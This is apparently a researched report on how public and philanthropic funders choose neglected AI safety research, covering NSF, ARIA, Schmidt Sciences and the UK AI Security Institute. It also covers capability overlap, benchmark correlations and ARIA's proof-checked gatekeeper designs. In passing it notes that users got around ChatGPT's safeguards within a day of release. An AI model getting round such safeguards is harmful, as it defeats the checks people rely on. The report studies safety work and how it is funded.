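# How Newer Public and Philanthropic Funders Choose AI Safety Research That Companies Neglect

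## What is a neglected area of AI safety, and what is capability overlap?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Technical work includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, studying how they work internally, and proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the largest models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies also make money from the models, which may lead them to neglect some safety problems.

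Since 2023, several funders outside the AI companies have started programmes for technical safety research. The US National Science Foundation ran *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now archived, with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. *Safeguarded AI* belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, describes its grants in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The newest large fund is *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government institute that tests advanced AI models.

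| Programme | Launched | Sum | Who decides | Main area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | No total on the programme page | The foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Machine-learning systems with rigorous evidence of safety |
| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59 million | ARIA, with a Programme Director in charge | Mathematical proof that systems meet their specifications |
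| Schmidt Sciences: Science of Trustworthy AI | 2025 | No total on the programme page | Schmidt Sciences | Understanding and evaluating the safety of advanced models |
| UK AI Security Institute: The Alignment Project | 2025 | Over £27 million | The institute, with outside experts advising on direction | Making AI systems act as people intend |

### Why a company might leave useful research undone

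Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, makes the economic case for such programmes. It concludes that competing firms will spend too little on research, because research produces information and information is cheap to copy. In Arrow's example, a firm that discovers that a metal resists high heat can perhaps charge people who use the metal. It is much harder to charge a rival that uses the result to decide to test chemically related metals.

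A hypothetical safety project costs £10 million and would be worth £50 million to the world, but the company that pays for it can expect only £6 million back in sales and goodwill. A company that cares only about profit would drop the project because it would lose £4 million.

Arrow gave two further reasons. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure a firm against failure, since the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Information also has increasing returns, because finding it costs the same whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research. A firm can profit from basic research mainly by keeping others from using it, which slows everyone's work. He proposed that government, or another body not driven by profit and loss, pay for research. He acknowledged that it would still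 be hard to decide how much to spend and to get value for the money.

In Arrow's argument, a firm loses out because others copy its knowledge. An AI company may also lack a motive to do safety research because the people its products hurt are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that an AI system fabricates without the victim's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. Competition weakens the motive further, since a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful one.

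Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that the benefits of safety spread to everyone while whoever does the work bears the costs, so each company or country is tempted to wait for someone else to pay. The paper adds that the inputs to safety research, such as computing power and skilled people, are ordinary private goods, and only the resulting knowledge is public. Grants therefore pay for private inputs to produce public knowledge.

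Companies still do some safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified three commercial motives for it: reputation, regulation and usefulness. A chatbot that insults people hurts its maker's reputation, a company may need to explain a model's decisions to satisfy a regulator, and some safety work makes a better product.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a formal model in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. They tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a cheaper and safer chatbot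 wins customers from rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its fees return only part of the value that its safety work creates for everybody downstream.

So underinvestment does not necessarily occur at every firm or in every kind of safety. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and it excludes catastrophic risks. The general argument is probably stronger for catastrophic risks, since a firm cannot easily sell protection against an event that would mostly hurt people other than the buyer, but this is an inference that the model does not test.

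A neglected area is research that companies do little of compared with its value to society, usually because they cannot capture the benefit. The comparison with value matters because companies also do little research on things that are not worth studying. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic and existential risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use "neglectedness" only for how underexplored a problem is. They assess separately how much risk solving it would remove and how much progress more resources would bring. A funder needs to know all three. Counting published papers gives at best a rough measure of how underexplored a problem is, because companies keep some of their safety work private.

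An area's neglect is different from a grant's additionality, which is what the grant brings about that would not have happened without it. A professor working in a thoroughly neglected area may have had a second funder ready to pay for the same project, in which case the grant changes little. In a crowded area, a grant may change a lot if it builds a shared tool that every laboratory wants and none will pay for. Delaney and colleagues warned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste money duplicating that work. Nobody can observe additionality directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the grant, so funders have to argue for it.

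Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy besides grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for developers of the most advanced AI, supports public grants for exploratory safety research on much the same grounds as Arrow. It also raises the possibility that compulsory insurance could push insurers or AI firms to pay for shared research themselves. If governments used insurance this way, some areas neglected today would no longer be.

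### Spillover and redundancy

General capability is how well an AI system does across many ordinary tasks, measured by a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests used on many models). Capability overlap is the extent to which safety work and general capability advance together, as they often do.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued for choosing safety work by this overlap in the same 2022 paper. They urged researchers to show that a method improves safety more than ordinary progress would have, and to keep its side effects on general capability small. At the time, Hendrycks held fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, which later became partners in the first of the four programmes.

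Overlap takes two forms that are easily confused. One is spillover, in which the safety work itself makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Delaney and colleagues note that it began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that people prefer clever answers, so training on their preferences can amount to training for intelligence.

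Redundancy happens when the safety property improves anyway as AI gets more capable. Suppose a team wants a grant for a filter that catches a chatbot's simple arithmetic errors in medicine doses. The filter doesn't make the chatbot more capable, so there is no spillover. But if next year's chatbot makes almost no such errors, the filter will have improved safety for one year at most.

A project can also have spillover without redundancy. Suppose models hide their mistakes more as they improve, and a new training method stops this but also makes them better at long tasks. The research would not be redundant, because waiting would not solve the problem, but it would speed up AI development.

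Redundancy and spillover give a funder different reasons to reject a grant. A redundant grant adds little because the improvement is coming anyway. This objection is only as strong as the forecast behind it, and it weakens if people will suffer harm before the better models arrive. A grant with spillover could do damage by hastening systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. How much weight this concern deserves depends on what one thinks of faster AI progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the effect of greater capability on safety mixed, since a smarter system avoids some accidents but can do more harm in the wrong hands.

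Even a funder who doesn't fear faster progress has reason to hesitate over spillover. Companies have an incentive to pay for work that improves their products, so a grant for that work is again less additional.

A funder that refuses every project with capability spillover may turn down important safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list "Safety-Capability Entanglement" among the main obstacles to treating AI safety as a public good, because some important safety measures may advance capability and others may need advanced capability to work at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that researchers must advance capability to study long-term safety problems. They answered that plenty of neglected problems did not require this, and that safety researchers could wait for the rest of the field to supply the capability. That is a decent answer for a researcher choosing among projects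 in 2022, but a less satisfying one for a funder whose most promising proposal is entangled with capability.

Uncertainty about spillover can also be harmful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the simulations, fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be did little harm, except when safety work also advanced capability. The scenario rests on assumed risk levels, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

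### Putting a number on redundancy

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, again including Hendrycks, proposed a way to measure redundancy. The title refers to passing off ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They ran a set of language models on a dozen general benchmarks and reduced the results to one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the models differ most. They then scored the same models on a safety test. The capability correlation is how closely the two rankings agree.

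The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no overall tendency) to −1 (the reverse order). With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models, V to Z, and two invented safety tests. Rank 1 is the most capable model, or the safest.

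| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Squared gap, A | Rank on test B | Squared gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 26 |

With five models, the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120, so test A gets 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and test B gets 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

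The 0.9 correlation suggests that test A mostly tracks general capability, so a grant to raise scores on it may fund gains that the next generation of models will bring anyway. For comparison, Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and they counted anything below 0.4 as low. Many real safety tests correlated highly with capability. But a correlation of 0.9 does not prove that capability causes the safety. Perhaps the companies with the best models also spend the most on safety training, and the scores would fall if they stopped. The correlation also does not prove that targeted work is futile. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that image classifiers' ability to spot unfamiliar inputs rose with their ordinary accuracy, yet some methods improved that ability with little change in accuracy.

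Judging by the −0.3, more capable models do slightly worse on test B, so waiting for better models probably wouldn't help. But five models provide only weak evidence. There are 120 ways to order them, and 41 of those give −0.3 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result about a third of the time. The same count for test A is 5 in 120. Even a well-established low correlation would not show that the test is any good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave out random scores would also tend to have a correlation near zero, so a funder who chose areas by low correlation alone could end up funding work on a test that measures nothing.

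The number also doesn't measure spillover. It describes a test across existing models, while spillover depends on the particular method. Two projects could both aim to improve results on test B, with one leaving general capability unchanged and the other raising it sharply. Measuring spillover requires applying the method to a model and running general benchmarks before and after, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended for every safety paper. Funders reading proposals usually can't run this check because the method doesn't exist yet.

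## How did the US National Science Foundation rule out safety gains that come only from better performance?

On 27 February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, posted the call for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It planned to spend $20 million in two equal rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, a quarter of the planned total, for research on how to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. Good Ventures was also a partner, but the call contains no separate figure for its share.

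Applicants could request up to $800,000 for a Foundation Project lasting up to three years, or up to $1.5 million for a Synergy Project lasting up to four. The foundation expected to make at most five of the smaller awards and four of the larger in each round, which would total $10 million at full budget. Only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply, so no AI company could win a grant.

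### End-to-end safety

The foundation uses "learning-enabled system" to mean any system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps doctors read scans. Researchers usually judge these components by their score on a fixed set of test examples. The foundation thought this gave limited assurance in high-stakes settings, where conditions may be unlike those in the test. It also accepted that it may be impossible to verify a learned component for every possible input. So it asked for guarantees that hold in a realistic but suitably pessimistic environment, along with monitoring for unforeseen dangers.

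The guarantees had to be end-to-end, covering the whole system. Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest X-rays and put the urgent ones first. The hospital can learn little about patients from the software's accuracy on test images if alerts reach the wrong ward or the hospital buys a new scanner. An end-to-end property would concern the patients, for instance how many people with a collapsed lung wait too long for a doctor.

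Every proposal needed four sections with fixed headings. The right-hand column below fills them in for the invented X-ray system.

| Section | What the foundation asked for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system, and why they suit it | An image classifier that ranks scans by urgency, because hand-written rules work badly on X-rays |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what end-to-end safety means, in mathematical or empirical terms, and why it is critical | At most one patient in 1,000 with a collapsed lung waits over an hour, with a stated margin of error |
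| Safety Plan | The assumptions about the environment, and a technique for establishing how far the safety property holds | Adult patients, three known scanner models and a doctor always on duty; a statistical bound on missed cases |
| Validation | A plan to test the technique through simulation, prototypes and work on real systems | A trial on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data |

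The foundation returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections, and any Synergy proposal that had no experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

Michael Littman, who directed NSF's main division for AI, told Federal News Network that the programme was looking for software that stays safe as it keeps adapting to new data. One winning team built its project around that goal. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes how Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania took "end-to-end" to mean the full cycle of designing and deploying a system. Their four-legged robot first trains on varied and deliberately difficult conditions. In use, it tries to recognise when it has met something outside its training, and it balances staying safe against learning more about the new situation. The new data then goes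 into the next round of design. Matni's example was a robot that slips on a patch of oil, because it can learn more about falling from one slip than from a long walk on flat ground. He was willing to lose a few robots along the way, which is reasonable for search and rescue but much less so for a hospital.

### What the foundation would not fund

Four scope clauses in the call each ruled out a kind of work before any scoring. One excluded proposals to apply existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness, rare extreme risks, uncertainty or changing conditions of use. For example, a team could not get a grant just for installing an off-the-shelf image classifier in a new hospital. A broader clause excluded any work on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety.

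The foundation also excluded research on securing systems against people who attack them deliberately. It gave no reason, but it may have expected other programmes to cover the subject, since Littman mentioned that NSF had set up many for particular problems in AI and computer security. Projects could still use methods that imitate an attack. Matni planned to use adversarial training, in which designers pick the worst conditions they expect and train the system to cope with them. A winning project at the University of Virginia creates rare but realistic traffic scenarios that may make self-driving software fail. Both projects address dangers that arise by chance rather than from an attacker. A project to stop users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions would presumably have been excluded.

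The National Science Foundation excluded proposals that make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures "unrelated to safety". It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a measure.

### Two proposals for the same hospital

Suppose the X-ray software reads 10,000 scans a year. Of these, 9,500 come from scanners like those in its training data, and it gets 5% of those scans wrong. The other 500 come from a new portable scanner, and it gets 40% of those wrong. That makes 675 errors a year.

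One team proposes to train a larger model on many more scans of the familiar type, which cuts the error rate on them to 3% but doesn't help with the portable scanner. Another team proposes to keep the model unchanged and add a detector that sends scans unlike the training data to a radiologist. The detector flags 80% of the portable scans and mistakenly flags 4% of the familiar ones. In this example, the radiologist corrects every error in the flagged scans, and the false alarms contain the usual share of errors.

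| | Errors on familiar scans | Errors on portable scans | All errors | Extra scans for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 475 | 200 | 675 | 0 |
| More accurate model | 285 | 200 | 485 | 0 |
| Detector for unfamiliar scans | 456 | 40 | 496 | 780 |

The more accurate model prevents slightly more errors and takes up none of the radiologist's time. Yet the foundation meant to exclude this proposal, because its safety gain comes from a better score on an ordinary measure. The foundation didn't explain why, but a company can sell accuracy, and next year's model may well be more accurate anyway. The detector helps where the software performs worst, and it may help again when the hospital buys another unfamiliar machine.

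A reviewer would still be unsure how to apply the words "unrelated to safety". Any error by a program that reads X-rays may hurt a patient, so accuracy is arguably a safety measure and the clause, taken literally, would not apply. The reviewer would have to decide whether reading chest X-rays counts as a standard task, and the foundation gave no guidance on that.

The accuracy team could instead add portable scans to its training data. If errors on those scans fell from 200 to 50, overall accuracy would rise from 93.25% to 94.75%. The team could describe this as an ordinary accuracy gain or as "safe generalization in unseen domains", which the foundation listed among its notions of safety. A strict reviewer might object that training on portable scans means the domain is no longer unseen. But choosing data well can be safety work even though its benefit appears as accuracy. Federal News Network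 illustrated the programme's concern with data by comparing a face-recognition system trained on 120 evenly varied faces with one trained on 10,000 white faces, and the smaller, more balanced set gave better results.

The detector has a similar problem. Many detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, which is often more informative in a better classifier, so detection tends to improve along with accuracy. Suppose a project raises the share of portable scans that a hospital's detector catches from 60% to 80%, but retraining the classifier alone would have raised it to 74%. Then 14 of the 20 points are a downstream effect of better performance, and "primarily" seems to apply. Nobody would have those figures until the research was done.

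### Who shaped the wording?

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks argued for choosing safety work that improves safety more than ordinary progress would. He announced the call in a forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* (2023). He wrote that the call had taken "a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. He also quoted the clause on downstream effects and told readers that it excluded research with high "capabilities externalities", meaning spillover.

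One reader disagreed and made the stronger argument, which was that the clause excluded only work that makes systems safer by removing incompetence, as standard measures define it. It might not exclude work that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances), or tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for building stronger ones. The clause restricts how a project improves safety, not what other effects the project has. It would allow a monitoring method that made models far more capable as a side effect, provided that the safety benefit came directly from the monitoring.

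The clause comes closer to excluding redundant research, but it would still allow some. For example, a team might train a chatbot specifically to stop inventing references. The clause would not exclude this project, because the safety gain would be direct, even if the next generation of chatbots would have stopped inventing references anyway.

The evidence that Hendrycks influenced the wording is circumstantial. The 2022 argument and the clause share a principle, and Hendrycks evidently knew how long the negotiation had lasted. But the post doesn't identify the negotiators or the clause's drafter. The call lists four NSF programme directors as contacts but no drafter. Open Philanthropy's short description of its grant covers guaranteeing safety and doesn't mention capability overlap.

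### How the foundation chose

A programme officer handled each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts. The experts judged it on NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). For this programme they also judged the content of the four compulsory sections. The programme officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to a division director.

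The clause on downstream effects was not among these criteria. The foundation did not tie it to any measurement, such as a benchmark score before and after the work, and set no threshold for "primarily". It warned that it would return proposals with missing sections but gave no such warning about the scope clauses. Programme officers may still have rejected proposals about improving accuracy as out of scope. Because the foundation keeps reviews confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often that happened.

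The compulsory sections probably helped enforce the clause. A team offering only a better model would have struggled to write a Safety Plan, which required it to state its assumptions about the environment and a technique for establishing that the system is safe under them. A skilled applicant could get around this by measuring accuracy on suitably difficult data and calling the result a safety guarantee. Whether the experts would have accepted that depends on how seriously they took the clause.

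Reviewers also had no instruction to consider whether the research was neglected or would have happened without the grant, though they had to ask whether the applicants had adequate resources. The call's description of the programme doesn't discuss what AI companies were already doing.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review, see reviews without the reviewers' names, and read the grantees' reports. NSF made the award decisions and barred employees of the two philanthropies from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. If the philanthropies influenced what counted as safety research, they most likely did so earlier, when the partners agreed on the terms. FedScoop's *Director of NSF's AI division discusses the tech's limits and opportunities* described them as affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good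 and has many members who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of the winning projects were about robots, vehicles and power systems.

### What won

On 31 October 2023 NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned. Eight of the projects concerned autonomous machines, power systems or the learning and control methods behind them. Princeton University, for example, is developing a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary, and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University are working on verifying autonomous systems in uncertain environments. The University of Wisconsin-Madison received a grant for algorithms that detect data outside the normal range, which are similar to the invented detector.

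Only two projects dealt mainly with generative AI, which produces text or other content. Harvard University proposed mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT. The University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign proposed to verify and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate.

A project led by the University of Michigan shows how the clause could allow spillover. It uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of results an action might have instead of only the average. Knowing this range directly improves safety by helping the system avoid rare disasters. It might also improve the system's general performance, but the clause gave reviewers no reason to ask whether it would.

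The second round funded broadly similar work. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, an abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, describes a project by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis that runs from October 2024 to September 2027. The project combines learning that uses an explicit model of the environment with learning that doesn't. CPS-VO also lists a project by Bo Han of George Mason University on finding and repairing faults in self-driving software when a collision is near. The foundation's archived programme page has no total for both rounds, but if the second kept to its planned $10 million, the two came to about $21 million.

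The call may explain this pattern. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, noted that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods (proving properties of systems mathematically) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. Control researchers have long defined safety as keeping a machine inside a set of safe states, so they can easily write down a safety property and its assumptions. Alur and colleagues pointed out that safety is less well defined for a chatbot and depends more on context. A requirement to state a precise end-to-end property is therefore easier to meet for a drone that must not hit the ceiling than for a chatbot that must not mislead people.

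The February 2025 workshop brought in researchers on language models and learning theory to widen the field. One of its four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which the foundation had excluded two years earlier. Alur and colleagues also argued, as the call had not, that safety is less of a priority for the AI industry because it is hard to make money from, and that government should therefore fund academics to study it. As government-funded academics, they have an interest in this conclusion, though Arrow's economics would also lead us to expect it.

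### After the programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) page for the archived programme does not mention a successor. The *Artificial Intelligence* chapter of NSF's fiscal 2026 budget request lists the explainability and robustness of AI decisions among general AI research topics such as computer vision and language technology.

The closest thing to a successor is a joint programme between NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, which DARPA announced on 1 June 2026 in *AI Forge* (2026). The programme funds university research on understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, keeping their behaviour within limits that people can check, and helping them withstand deliberate attack. NSF justified these choices by arguing that many of the AI problems most important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use.

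But AI companies helped define the problems. According to DARPA, the research challenges came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from government. Companies know which problems they are leaving alone, but they also gain when the government pays universities to solve their problems, and DARPA presents access to university talent as a benefit to the companies on its *AI Forge* page. A funder worried about additionality would want to know which research the companies would have funded themselves.

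The agencies' attitude to general capability is also quite different from 2023. They expect the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and government, and NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

Selection is faster and less academic. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit one short proposal per cycle, chosen teams pitch their projects, and a Governing Council picks the winners. Projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million. By late August 2026 the forum had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a new fourth area for the second cycle, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise.

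## Why did ARIA bet on mathematical guarantees?

ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, sets three conditions for its programmes. A programme should aim at something that would change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The US National Science Foundation did not set this last condition for its safety grants.

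David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. He had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In February 2024 ARIA published his thesis, which explained the reasoning behind the programme. The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first call for proposals offered £3.5 million for mathematical theory.

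ARIA argued that advanced AI could bring benefits larger than the industrial revolution's but also carried severe risks, including human extinction. Most safety work tried to make existing models behave better, and ARIA thought nobody could rely on those techniques, even in combination. It wanted AI to have the kind of numerical safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

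ARIA claimed that "very little R&D effort" went into such guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. It said this was because most people thought the approach either wouldn't work, or would take too long and produce too little of value compared with simply using the most advanced models.

ARIA thought this research was neglected because people didn't believe in it. The cause of neglect in Arrow's economics is different, and a successful government project would not remove it. If ARIA was right, one convincing demonstration could end the neglect, and it planned to hold its demonstration in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. But if the sceptics were right, companies were sensibly ignoring a bad idea, and the area was never neglected in the sense that matters to a funder.

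ARIA gave no figures for spending or researcher numbers to support its claim. Some of the National Science Foundation's grants from a few months earlier paid for mathematical verification, but that programme leaned towards robots, vehicles and power systems. ARIA wanted guarantees for systems built from the most advanced general-purpose models, and its claim is more plausible for that narrower field.

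ARIA also hoped to change how rival AI developers behave. It used a simplified game-theory model in which each player decides whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. ARIA estimated that the prevailing view at the time was that this approach would take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI, in which case no player would want the deal. If the programme succeeded, that view might shift to 13 years and 6%, and cooperating would then be rational for each player as long as the others did too. These figures are assumptions. By May 2026, ARIA thought that timely international agreement had become less likely.

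### Testing and proof

Evaluators usually test a model by asking it a finite set of questions and estimating how often the answers are unsafe. They also use red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. ARIA objected that evaluators learn a lot when they find a problem, but if they find none, they still know little about how the model would answer questions they didn't ask.

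Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and its designers simulate 3,000 days of random weather and demand without an overflow. If the true chance of an overflow were $p$ per day, the chance of 3,000 days without one would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That is 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so the designers can say with 95% confidence that the daily risk is below about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 days without an overflow, and for one in a million they would need about 3 million.

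The result also has another limitation that more simulation doesn't remove: it covers only days like those in the sample. Suppose the controller always fails when demand drops to zero overnight, which happens on one random day in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 random days has a 74% chance of not including such a day. A closed valve downstream or a saboteur could then cause that condition every night.

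In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) concluded that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean million miles. More importantly, they argued that the figure could become wrong without any change to the car, for instance if people started driving more aggressively around it. They also noted that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

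ARIA preferred a guarantee of this form:

$$\forall C \in \mathcal{I}: \quad \Pr(\text{trajectory is unsafe} \mid C) \le p$$

Here $C$ is one set of starting conditions, $\mathcal{I}$ is the family of all plausible ones, and a trajectory is everything that happens once the system starts running. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every". The family can be infinite, so nobody could test every case.

ARIA's limit must hold "for every" condition, so it is stricter than a limit on average risk. A controller that is perfectly safe on 9,999 days out of 10,000 but certain to overflow the tank on the other day has an average risk of 1 in 10,000. It would meet an average limit of 1 in 10,000 but fail ARIA's, because its risk is 100% under one of the conditions.

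ARIA's example of a safety requirement does use the figure of 1 in 10,000. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\Pr_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v,\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v,\omega)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

where $v$ is a person and $\omega$ stands for everything left to chance in one run, such as the weather. The model runs the same events twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The limit applies to the chance that somebody comes to harm only in the run with the AI. If a storm floods a house either way, it doesn't count. The example leaves open how long a run lasts, which matters a good deal: 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year.

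### How a gatekeeper would work

ARIA uses "gatekeeper" to mean a safeguard that lets an AI system act only when the system has been proved safe for the task. The water tank example is simple enough to show each part.

Work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. ARIA wanted AI to help experts write these models, and people to review every change, much as programmers review code. Suppose the tank holds 100 cubic metres, the pump delivers up to 5 a minute, and the town uses anywhere between 0 and 3 a minute. An instruction to the pump takes a minute to have any effect. If $x$ is the water in the tank, $q$ the water already on its way, $d$ the town's use and $u$ the amount the AI orders now, then after one minute

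$$x' = x + q - d, \qquad q' = u$$

The model allows for any pattern of demand within the range, so it can include human behaviour without predicting it.

The next part is the specification, which states precisely which behaviour is acceptable. For the tank, it is $x \le 100$ at all times. In harder cases, ARIA wanted the people affected to deliberate about how much risk to accept.

An AI system then searches for a controller that meets the specification and a proof that it does. A first attempt might run the pump at full power whenever the tank contains 95 or less, since full power adds 5 and the tank's limit is 100. The search would find a counterexample. If the tank contains 95, another 5 is on its way and nobody is using water, the controller still orders 5 more, and the tank reaches 100 after one minute and 105 after two. The designers can feed the counterexample back into training.

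A second attempt stops the pump whenever the tank holds more than 90. Its proof certificate, the evidence that a small, trusted program can check, is a barrier function. This is a formula whose value stays at or below zero as long as the system is safe:

$$B = x + q - 100$$

In words, $B$ is the water in the tank plus the water on its way, minus the tank's capacity. The checker has to confirm that:

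- $B$ is at or below zero at the start. With 40 in the tank and the pump off, it is −60.
- $B$ is above zero whenever the tank has overflowed. If $x$ is more than 100, then $B$ must be positive, since $q$ is never negative.
- If $B$ is at or below zero now, it will be a minute later. The new value is $x + q - d + u - 100$. If $x$ is above 90, the controller orders nothing and $B$ can't rise. If $x$ is 90 or less, then $x + q$ is at most 95, and a further 5 brings $B$ to zero at most.

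So $B$ never becomes positive and the tank never overflows, whatever the town does and however long the system runs. A few lines of algebra cover infinitely many patterns of demand, including the quiet night that a sample of 3,000 random days would probably miss.

Certificates for real systems are much harder to find. A power grid has a huge number of variables, and both its controller and the certificate may have to be neural networks. But checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. If the checker is sound, nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, or even understand the proof.

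ARIA proposed pairing the AI with a backup controller that only keeps the system safe while it runs. For the tank, the backup stops the pump. Before each action, a fast check tests whether the backup could still recover afterwards, which here means whether $x + q + u$ is at most 100. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous minute's check has already shown that it can keep the tank safe. This arrangement allows the AI to be a black box and gives it more freedom than a fixed rule would. With 93 in the tank and nothing on its way, the check allows another 5, whereas the rule of stopping above 90 would forbid it.

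ARIA later revised its thesis to accept weaker guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of checking a system from level 0 to level 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. ARIA's revised plans include level 7. A level 7 method would cover every possible case if it ran forever, but at any given moment nobody knows how much is left. A level 8 method also provides a formula for how much is left. Level 7 guarantees therefore have some of the drawbacks of testing, but ARIA included them partly because it was unsure whether AI could find full proofs.

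### Three areas and the doubts behind them

ARIA divided the programme into three areas, and aimed each at a reason people gave for thinking that guarantees would fail.

| Area | Sceptical claim | What ARIA planned to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (at first called "Scaffolding") | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, for example of power grids or epidemics, with a checker for proofs |
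| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A learned controller that, in simulation, has proven limits on its risk and also beats uncertified controllers on performance and resilience |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation using one in its actual operations |

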